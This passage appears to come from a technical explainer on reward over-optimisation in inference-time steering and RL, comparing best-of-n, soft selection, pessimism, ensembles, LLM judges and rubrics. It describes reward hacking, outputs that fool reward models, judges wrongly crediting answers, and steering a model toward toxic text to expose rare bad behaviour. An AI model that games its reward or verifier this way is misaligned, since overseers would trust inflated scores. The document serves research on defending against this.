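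Another method uses more compute to estimate V from k sampled completions at each step. With k = 1, it gives on average the same result as the shortcut in this example. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the outputs move away from the k = 1 result by at most the order of √(log k), so using more samples corrects the error very slowly.

Reward damping, their correction that takes less compute, divides the guidance strength by 1 + 2σ_t²/β, where σ_t² is the remaining variance of the finished output given x_t. In the example, guidance rises from a third of full strength at the start to full strength at the end, and this schedule gives exactly the tilted distribution. The variance is unknown for real pictures, so the user has to tune it.

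They also tested damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the brightness of a circle in the top right corner minus the brightness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle, while damped guidance also got a high reward but kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue instead. These few example pictures don't show how often damping helps. But the reward was the same in each pair, so part of the damage must have come from how guidance used it.

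Kim and colleagues, who combine gradients with sequential Monte Carlo, also weaken the reward early in generation, a technique called tempering. Without tempering, their method raised the aesthetic score, but the pictures scored low on ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, even with 32 generated in parallel. With tempering, four or eight were enough for high scores on both.

### Pass-or-fail rewards have no useful gradient

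A pass-or-fail check gives an image the same score after almost any small change. The gradient of that score is zero everywhere except at the boundary between passing and failing, where the score jumps and the gradient is undefined. Gradient guidance therefore can't use these checks directly, even though they are the most reliable kind of reward.

Dandapanthula and Boffi give an example in which the base model's outputs fall equally often into two well-separated groups, and only those in one group pass. If the penalty for failing were large, the ideal rule would choose the passing group almost every time. Guidance from any finite number of sampled completions has no effect, so half the outputs still fail. Best-of-n returns a passing output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 99.9% for n = 10.

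A smooth reward can cause a similar problem if the better pictures are very different from the one in progress. In another FLUX.1 test, a vision-language model judged whether a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Its score had a gradient, but guidance exploited the judge, and damping the guidance helped only slightly. Best-of-n, which starts again from different noise instead of pushing an unpromising picture, helped substantially.

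This may explain why Kim and colleagues found that three guidance methods under-optimised their target scores, while fine-tuning over-optimised them. Guidance can distort a picture by following nearby increases in reward and still fail to reach a much better kind of picture, so over-optimisation and a low average score can occur together.

Developers who want a gradient can train a smooth network to imitate the check, but the network will have the errors of a learned reward. Kim and colleagues tried a version of this with an aesthetic score, which they treated as a black box and could query only 1,024 times. A generator fine-tuned against the learned substitute reached 6.88 on the real aesthetic score but −0.31 on ImageReward. Their own sampling method, which used the same kind of substitute without retraining the generator, reached 6.77 and 1.25. The substitute worked for the aesthetic score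 in both cases, but fine-tuning damaged the ImageReward score far more.

Drug designers often have to rely on a substitute too, guiding molecule generators toward higher predicted binding to a protein because a laboratory binding test can't supply a gradient. A high predicted score needs the same caution as a high aesthetic score until somebody makes and tests the molecule.

### Steering by sampling

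Sampling methods need only a reward's score, not its gradient, so they work with any reward. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) use Feynman–Kac steering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo that scores the predicted clean version of each unfinished picture at a few steps during generation. Its early scores have the same prediction error as gradient guidance. A bad score can make it keep the wrong picture, but can't push the pixels toward a flaw in the reward model.

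The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward. A separate benchmark, GenEval, measured how closely the pictures followed their prompts.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.187 | 0.44 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.668 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.737 | 0.52 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 pictures | 0.898 | 0.54 |
| The same with gradients | 1.290 | 0.56 |

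Gradient guidance and best-of-4 raised ImageReward by similar amounts, but only best-of-4 clearly improved prompt fidelity. Adding gradients to Feynman–Kac steering also raised the reward much more than the prompt-fidelity benchmark score. These results are the most direct evidence here that a gain in reward reflects less improvement in prompt fidelity when it comes from a gradient. However, they cover one old model and one guidance setting, and the reward and benchmark scores came from different sets of prompts. Gradient guidance was also slower, at 20 seconds compared with 8.1 for Feynman–Kac steering without gradients.

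Sampling also works for diffusion models that write text, where there may be no continuous quantity to adjust because tokens are discrete. To test whether steering could expose rare bad behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered one such model with a reward for toxic text. With eight samples in parallel, the share of toxic outputs rose from 0.3% to 64.7%.

### Scorers disagree about the best picture

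Sampling still favours whatever the scorer overrates. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this verifier hacking in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. They generated pictures with FLUX.1 for 200 varied prompts, with enough computing to try 96 starting noises per prompt, and kept the picture that one scorer rated highest. They then evaluated that picture with the other scorers and with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as a general judge. One of the scorers, CLIPScore, measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

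| Score used for selection | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for either aesthetics or prompt match lowered the other by only about 2%, and Gemini's rating rose in every case. Ma and colleagues say the losses were small because the search doesn't change the model, so every candidate is still a picture the model would normally produce. The search is also fairly light, with 96 candidates.

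The harm was greater when the task required precision. On a benchmark that checks whether objects have the colours, shapes and textures specified in the prompt, selecting for aesthetics lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting with ImageReward raised it to 0.74. An aesthetic scorer doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't penalise an attractive image for failing to match it.

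In experiments with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Ma and colleagues selected generated pictures by how confidently a classifier recognised the requested class. As the search grew, the pictures became easier to recognise but less varied, because the classifier scored each one separately and gave typical examples higher scores. Searching only near the first random noise kept more variety. Following the classifier's gradient through the whole generation process gave no significant advantage over trying nearby noises and took more computation.

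## Which search methods limit the damage from a learned reward?

When nobody can improve the reward model, a developer can still change how the search uses its scores. The calculations below compare the options using the earlier example, in which 10% of the base model's outputs are correct, 89.9% are wrong in ordinary ways and 0.1% are deceptive outputs that fool the reward model. The accuracy of best-of-n therefore peaks at about 95% for n = 44 and then falls toward zero. The calculations assume that ordinary wrong outputs score 0, correct ones 0.8 and deceptive ones 1.

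### Stopping early

The most direct remedy is to stop at the peak. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak with the help of some true rewards:

1. Collect outputs from the base model, and record both the learned score and the true reward of each.
2. Replace each score with its rank u, the fraction of outputs that score lower.
3. Find the n at which the average true reward stops rising.

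If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, the third step means solving

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, taken from 0 to 1.

In the example, the solution is n = 44. The developer can predict the result for every n from one labelled set, without running the search at each setting. The true rewards can come from people or from a judge that is too slow or expensive to use on every prompt.

The labelled set has to be large enough to contain the errors that matter. A set of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no deceptive ones. Accuracy would then appear to keep rising with n, and HedgeTune would not identify a point at which to stop. The limits of the single-peak theorem also apply to HedgeTune, so one n may be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

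Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods on 800 prompts, with 12,600 outputs per prompt. Small reward models with 44 million parameters provided the scores, and an established reward model, AlpacaRM, provided the "true" rewards. Where the true reward rose and then fell as steering increased, a well-chosen setting reached the peak. In some runs, steering by the small model's scores lowered the true reward from the start, so the best setting was no steering.

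Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels, based on their analysis of competing tails:

1. Generate and score at least 32 outputs.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the group with the higher mean as the correct outputs.
3. If the other group has the wider spread, compute the crossover point n* from the two means and spreads.
4. Stop once the number of outputs reaches n*, and return the one with the highest score. Otherwise, continue to the planned budget and update the fit along the way.

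The early-stopping rule was tested on scores from RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model that is especially prone to reward hacking. Where hacking occurred, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising with n, stopping early did not improve accuracy, as one would expect.

The rule replaces labels with an assumption about which group is correct. Yano and colleagues find that it rarely reverses the groups, but a common wrong answer with high scores would cause it to. The crossover point can also be far from the best n. In the earlier example where wrong outputs had a spread of 1.25, accuracy peaks at about 30 samples, but even a perfect fit would let the search run to about 2,980. A deceptive output that appears once in a thousand draws will usually not appear in the first 32.

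### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n, introduced in the first section, draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In the example, a typical batch of 1,000 contains 899 ordinary wrong outputs, 100 correct ones and one deceptive one. Best-of-n always returns the deceptive output from this batch. Soft best-of-n returns a correct one 65% of the time at β = 0.05, 94% at β = 0.12 and 35% at β = 0.5.

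Soft selection works here because the deceptive output scores only slightly higher than each of a hundred correct ones, which together outweigh it. If the deceptive output scored 5 instead of 1, no β would give a correct output even 18% of the time. Soft selection protects against moderate overestimates but not extreme ones.

HedgeTune can tune β as well as n. At the best β, rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs the method returns. If higher-ranked outputs were still better on average, sharper selection would help, and if they were worse, it would hurt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a related formula for the tilted distribution, which soft best-of-n approaches as n grows. Tilting multiplies each output's probability by a factor, and the change in average true reward equals the covariance between that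 factor and the true reward over the base model's outputs. A developer with labelled outputs from the base model can therefore estimate the effect of any β before using it.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 outputs for one prompt and made a higher score mean a lower true reward among the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best β had an average true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

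A test on robots gave smaller and less consistent gains. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose 75 short sequences of actions at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a fixed formula scored the prediction for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator but not to the one that carried out the chosen actions. The table gives the share of attempts that finished the task safely and the share that broke a safety rule, over 60 tasks with ten attempts each.

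| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75: safe completion | Best-of-75: violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Without steering, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. Each row of the table shows a different setting of soft selection. The researchers compared the settings on the same 60 tasks, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated. No setting was best for all three errors.

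With an error-free simulator, best-of-75 safely completed the task 49.8% of the time, less often than soft selection did with two of the faulty simulators. The difference may be due to chance. But even the error-free simulator predicted only five control steps ahead, so its score was a proxy for finishing the task, and soft selection may have helped correct for that mismatch too.

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, varies the number of samples instead. For each prompt, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If the developer first converts the scores to evenly spread ranks, the result is very close to a tilted distribution, with a KL divergence from the base model at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average score. The developer has to set only μ, rather than both n and β as in soft best-of-n.

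This makes the search an efficient way to raise the score, but the score is still wrong for the same outputs. In the example, Best-of-Poisson is right 94.5% of the time at μ = 45, nearly the same as best-of-44, and its accuracy then falls toward zero as μ grows. Choosing μ requires the same labelled data as choosing n.

### Pessimism toward rare outputs

Best-of-n uses a single number for two purposes. A larger n finds better outputs, but it also allows the search to make rare outputs much more likely. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called inference-time pessimism. It aims for the distribution q that maximises

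(average score under q) − β · ½ · Σ p(y) · ( q(y)/p(y) − 1 )².

The sum is the chi-squared divergence of q from the base model p. It grows with the square of the ratio q/p, whereas the KL divergence uses only the logarithm of that ratio. The solution multiplies each output's base probability by

w(y) = max( (r(y) − k)/β, 0 ),

where the cutoff k makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below k disappear. Above k, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, while in the tilted distribution it rises exponentially.

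The algorithm needs only samples and scores:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the k for which the weights of these outputs average one.
3. Go through a second set of N outputs and accept each with probability (r(y) − k)/(R − k), where R is the highest possible score. Reject every output that scores below k.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one more draw from the base model if none passes.

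In the running example, with N large enough to estimate k well, the results are:

| β | Cutoff k | Correct | Deceptive | Ordinary wrong | Average draws until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | 17% | 0.2% | 83% | 2 |
| 0.081 | 0 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 30 |
| 0.001 | 0.79 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 208 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1,000 |

Choosing β badly fails as completely as choosing n badly. But once β is set, increasing N doesn't move the result down the table, because the search stops at the first accepted output.

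The guarantee uses the quantities from the earlier regret bound: C for the base model's coverage, and ε² for the reward model's mean squared error. Once N is at least of the order of R/β, times a logarithm, the regret is at most of the order of

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

The number of samples doesn't appear in this bound. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the terms add up to about 0.09, ignoring constants. With the same values, the earlier bound for best-of-n is about 0.31 at the best n and increases for larger n. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method working from the same samples and scores can guarantee regret of lower order than √(C · ε²).

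This bound limits how bad the results can get, but Huang and colleagues note that a search that starts out better than the bound may still get worse as N grows. The developer also has to know the range of the scores and choose β, and the ideal β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

Penalising KL divergence instead would give the tilted distribution. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this distribution can miss the guarantee whatever β is. Rejection sampling from it can also take a number of draws that grows exponentially, rather than linearly, with R/β.

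In experiments on GSM8K with OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N as N increased, but kept rising with pessimism. The table compares best-of-8,192 with pessimism at its best β. It shows each method's improvement in accuracy over the base model, in per cent, for the small model Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimism | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimism |
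|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism prevented the only clear loss, which occurred with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, and on GSM8K a better reward model mattered far more than a better search method. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but left n at 8,192.

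### Does best-of-n need replacing?

Huang and colleagues, including Adam Block, prove that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best n, while Sriraman and Block prove that with the best n it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Both theorems can be true because they measure different things.

Huang and colleagues judge a search by its average true reward, while Sriraman and Block judge it by its win rate against the base model. Suppose 99.9% of the base model's outputs have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.1% have a reward of 1. A search that always returns an ordinary output with a reward of 0.1 beats the base model 99.9% of the time, but its average reward is only 0.1, when 1 was possible. Best-of-n needs thousands of samples to find the exceptional outputs reliably, and with that many it is also likely to find the reward model's rare errors. The proof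 against best-of-n relies on outputs like these, which are too rare to affect the win rate much.

The two papers also measure the reward model's error differently, one by squared error and the other by ranking error. A model whose scores are all within 0.01 of the truth has a tiny squared error, but it may rank outputs almost at random if most of their true rewards differ by less than that. Conversely, Sriraman and Block prove that a small ranking error can't guarantee a small loss in average reward, so their result about win rates doesn't extend to rewards.

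The disagreement disappears when answers are either right or wrong. If a search is correct with probability a and the base model with probability b, the win rate is ½ + (a − b)/2, so the search's accuracy and win rate rise together. Both papers then find best-of-n close to optimal when n is well chosen. That may be why pessimism gained so little on GSM8K and MATH, which have right-or-wrong answers. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with the best n mostly matched or beat pessimism, or needed fewer samples.

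A well-chosen n is still necessary, so Sriraman and Block offer a variant that tolerates a large one. It draws N outputs, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks one of the best hundred. In the running example, those hundred typically include 99 correct outputs and one deceptive one, so the method returns a correct one 99% of the time. Drawing a million outputs would not change that figure. But with M = 1,000 and a very large N, it would return a deceptive output almost every time.

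The loss in win rate, compared with any better distribution q, is at most of the order of

E(M) + M · e + 1/N.

Here e is the share of pairs that the reward model misranks. E(M) is the part of q's probability that exceeds M times the base model's, which a search limited to a factor of M can't reproduce. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. The method doesn't require rejection sampling or knowing the range of the scores, but someone has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern. They also construct cases where chi-squared pessimism, even with the best β, does far worse by win rate than their variant.

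Neither measure suits every task. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a reply that opens with a refusal but then gives the harmful instructions. It may beat a reply that gives the same instructions directly, which improves the win rate even though the reply isn't acceptably safe. In their experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the highest average score possible at a given KL divergence, well ahead of three common training methods. Best-of-n therefore raises the score efficiently, but this helps only to the extent that the score is right.

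### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Chi-squared pessimism penalises all rare outputs in the same way, including those the reward model scores correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and adjust each output's score separately. Their method, caution, reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a program for reaching situations it predicts badly.

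1. Sample ordinary outputs from the base model and record the reward model's internal activations on each one, at a chosen layer.
2. Train a small second network to predict those activations. This takes prompts but no labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared error of the prediction. A large error suggests an output unlike the training samples.
4. Subtract λ times this error from the score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and return the candidate with the highest result.

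The researchers tested caution on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using OASST as the reward model and up to n = 512 samples. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, not on MATH-500 or BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
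| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on all three tests but did not remove it. More surprisingly, the last row shows that on two of the tests, returning the most familiar output and ignoring the reward model's score worked better than combining familiarity with the score. On GSM8K, the score added only about one percentage point. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a preference for typical answers, which would help for the same reason that majority voting does. That preference helps when the usual answer is right, but it would count against a rare correct solution to a hard problem.

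Training the small network to predict activations gave caution 81.0% accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512. Accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the network learned to predict the output of a random network, the usual technique in work on curiosity. Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under fairly strong assumptions.

### Ensembles share their mistakes

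Another approach is to score each candidate with several reward models, put the scores on a common scale and return the candidate with the highest average. An output that one model overrates is then less likely to be chosen unless the others overrate it too.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose J models each have errors with variance σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The error of the average then has variance

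σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ).

With four models, the variance falls to a quarter of the original if their errors are independent, but only to 0.625 of it if ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't bring the variance below half the original.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured this overlap and found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The typical error was therefore about 18% smaller than for a single model, whereas four independent models would have halved it. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because the researchers had to measure quality with another reward model, and they prove that noise in such a measure looks exactly like an error that all the models share.

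A second experiment used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. A very small language model wrote the answers, and only 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model. More elaborate rules, such as using the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, reached at most 10.8%, too small an improvement over the average to distinguish from chance.

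In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that reward models built on separately pretrained language models made a better ensemble than models that differed only in the random seed of their final training. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because some flaws appeared in every member. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, steering toward it approaches steering toward the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero, or toward the biased score if the models share a bias.

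Disagreement between the models doesn't expose a bias they all share. If all five add a point for confident wording, a confident wrong answer gets a higher score from every model, and the scores differ no more than before. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish an answer that deserves its high rating from one that all the models overrate. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the model's error, so if the true quality were higher by any amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be unchanged.

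### What caution costs

Apart from ensembles, these methods all restrict the search, which also keeps it from finding some good outputs. Suppose the base model writes a correct solution to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. Choosing at random from the tenth of outputs that the reward model ranks highest makes any output at most about ten times as likely, so it returns that solution at most about once in 1,000 tries, even if the solution ranks first. Drawing 50,000 samples and running an exact check on each would find it 99.3% of the time.

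The developer can loosen the limit, but then the search can also reach the reward model's rare errors. In the running example, suppose the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs were brilliant instead of deceptive and nothing else changed. Best-of-5,000 would return a brilliant output 99.3% of the time, and the top-tenth rule only 1% of the time. Any method that uses only the scores behaves the same in both cases, so a setting that protects the user in one gives up most of the possible gain in the other.

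Khattar and colleagues ran into this limit with a safety filter for their robot. The filter removed every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the best progress score. In the same set of situations, it chose 95 unsafe actions with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that all of them were safe, so a stricter filter on its predictions would also have let them through. HedgeTune is partly an exception because its labelled outputs add outside information, but it uses them only to decide how much to search. The reward model still chooses the output.

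## What can stand in for an exact check when a task has none?

No program can check exactly whether an essay is persuasive, medical advice is sound, or a proof in ordinary English is complete. To steer a model toward such qualities, a developer has to build a reward from other signals, and one of them nearly always comes from a language model acting as judge.

### How often are language-model judges wrong?

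Model judges do very well when the task is close to matching an answer against a reference. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model compared answers to MATH problems with the stored solution and graded 113 of 114 constructed cases correctly. Its one mistake was accepting an empty answer.

Without an answer key, the judge has to decide what makes an answer good, and irrelevant features can affect its verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, changed such features one at a time and counted how often the verdict changed, beyond the changes that came from sending the same prompt twice. Swapping the positions of the two answers hardly affected the verdicts of the five language models from 2026 they tested, but it did affect those of all eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge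 that returns a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%.

Some recent language models still show position bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and a much smaller Qwen model changed 32%. A judge that gives consistent verdicts on repeated prompts can still have this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found severe position bias in two judges in commercial use, even though their test–retest reliability was above 0.95. The same evaluation found almost no preference for longer answers.

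Published agreement rates can also make judges look better than they are. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of comparisons, but guessing would give 50%, the judge has achieved only 60% of the possible improvement over guessing. In *Reliability without Validity*, correcting for chance in this way lowered the agreement figures on one benchmark by 34 to 41 percentage points.

Votes among judges suffer from shared mistakes, as ensembles of reward models do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* predicted the accuracy of such votes. Its predictions were typically off by eight or nine percentage points when it assumed the judges' errors were independent, and by less than one when it allowed for shared errors. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim et al. (2025) of more than 350 models,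 in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even across providers.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is the fraction of the total weight, ignoring signs, that belongs to desirable criteria the answer meets and undesirable ones it avoids. Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending a second drug that interacts with the first. An answer that states the dose, doesn't say when to see a doctor, and doesn't recommend the second drug scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

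The judge may mark a criterion wrongly, and the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first compared several judges' marks with those of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on answers from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are shares of all marks.

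| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

They then trained the model with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly credited since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited about one criterion in ten before training, but most of its new credits were wrong by the end because training had favoured answers that it overrated. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

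The pattern was the same on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer never stated, and accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were almost the same.

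Flaws in the rubric remained even with a better judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

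One likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer included something, and only 8.6% to whether it was correct or avoided a fault. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help. Their panel is also a set of language models, although it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

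In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a different fix. They attribute over-optimisation to rewards that can't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, so they write rubrics to separate the two. This fits the earlier finding that best-of-n depends on the highest scores, but the rubrics will still lack a criterion unless the person or model comparing two strong answers notices the fault it would catch.

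Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. They sample answers from the model while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it is to write those answers when it can't. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

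### A rule as a gate

Sometimes a program can check part of what matters. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems whose answers have such complicated formats that a simple match often rejects a correct one. They tested several checks on 750 answers.

| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 0.3% |
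| Best rule | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, lenient threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, strict threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The HERO training method combines a rule with a learned reward model. Answers the rule rejects get a reward between −α and α, and those it accepts get one between 1 − β and 1 + β. The learned score only decides where an answer falls within its range. With α and β both at 0.05, rejected answers get at most 0.05 and accepted ones at least 0.95, so the learned score can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one.

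The learned score is useful because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem. If the rule accepts or rejects them all, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that problem. Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems that a program could check, then measured its accuracy on other problems.

| Reward | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
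|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Rule alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

The gain on hard-to-check problems was much smaller for a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 32.6% with HERO and 30.3% with the rule alone. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times as large made little difference.

Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected answers, which is also where the method is least protected against over-optimisation. When every answer to a problem fails the rule, the learned score alone decides which ones training encourages. The narrow range doesn't help much there, because the algorithm normally rescales the differences between answers to the same problem. The accuracy gains suggest this did little harm with 2,000 problems, but a longer run would give the model more chances to exploit the reward model on its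 hardest problems.

Even the hard-to-check problems had reference answers, which an essay lacks. A program could still reject drafts that are too long or cite sources that don't exist, but judging everything else would depend on the learned score.

### Verifiers that reason before they score

A generative verifier writes out an analysis before scoring an answer, so it can work through a difficult step. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to find the one fully correct program among two to five candidates without running any of them. Reasoning before the verdict helped little at 1.5 billion parameters but was essential at 14 billion. However, the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues showed that a judge that reasons can be more accurate on a fixed test and still train a worse writer.

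Proofs in ordinary language are a demanding case. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can ruin a proof in which every later step follows correctly, and that nothing on the surface need give the error away. DeepSeek, which had refused to use neural rewards for R1's reasoning, used one for proofs because a match on the final answer can't grade them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built it in stages:

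1. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. A verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and then predict its grade.
3. Because a verifier could predict the right grade while inventing the faults, a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the listed faults were real. Its scores became part of the verifier's reward.
4. A generator learned to write proofs, with the verifier's grade as its reward, and to grade its own work.

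The generator's reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for honest self-assessment. This favours admitting failure, since a worthless proof gets 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies its faults and 0 if the self-assessment presents the proof as complete. But a flawed proof gets the full reward of 1 if the verifier wrongly gives it full marks and the self-assessment also rates it correct.

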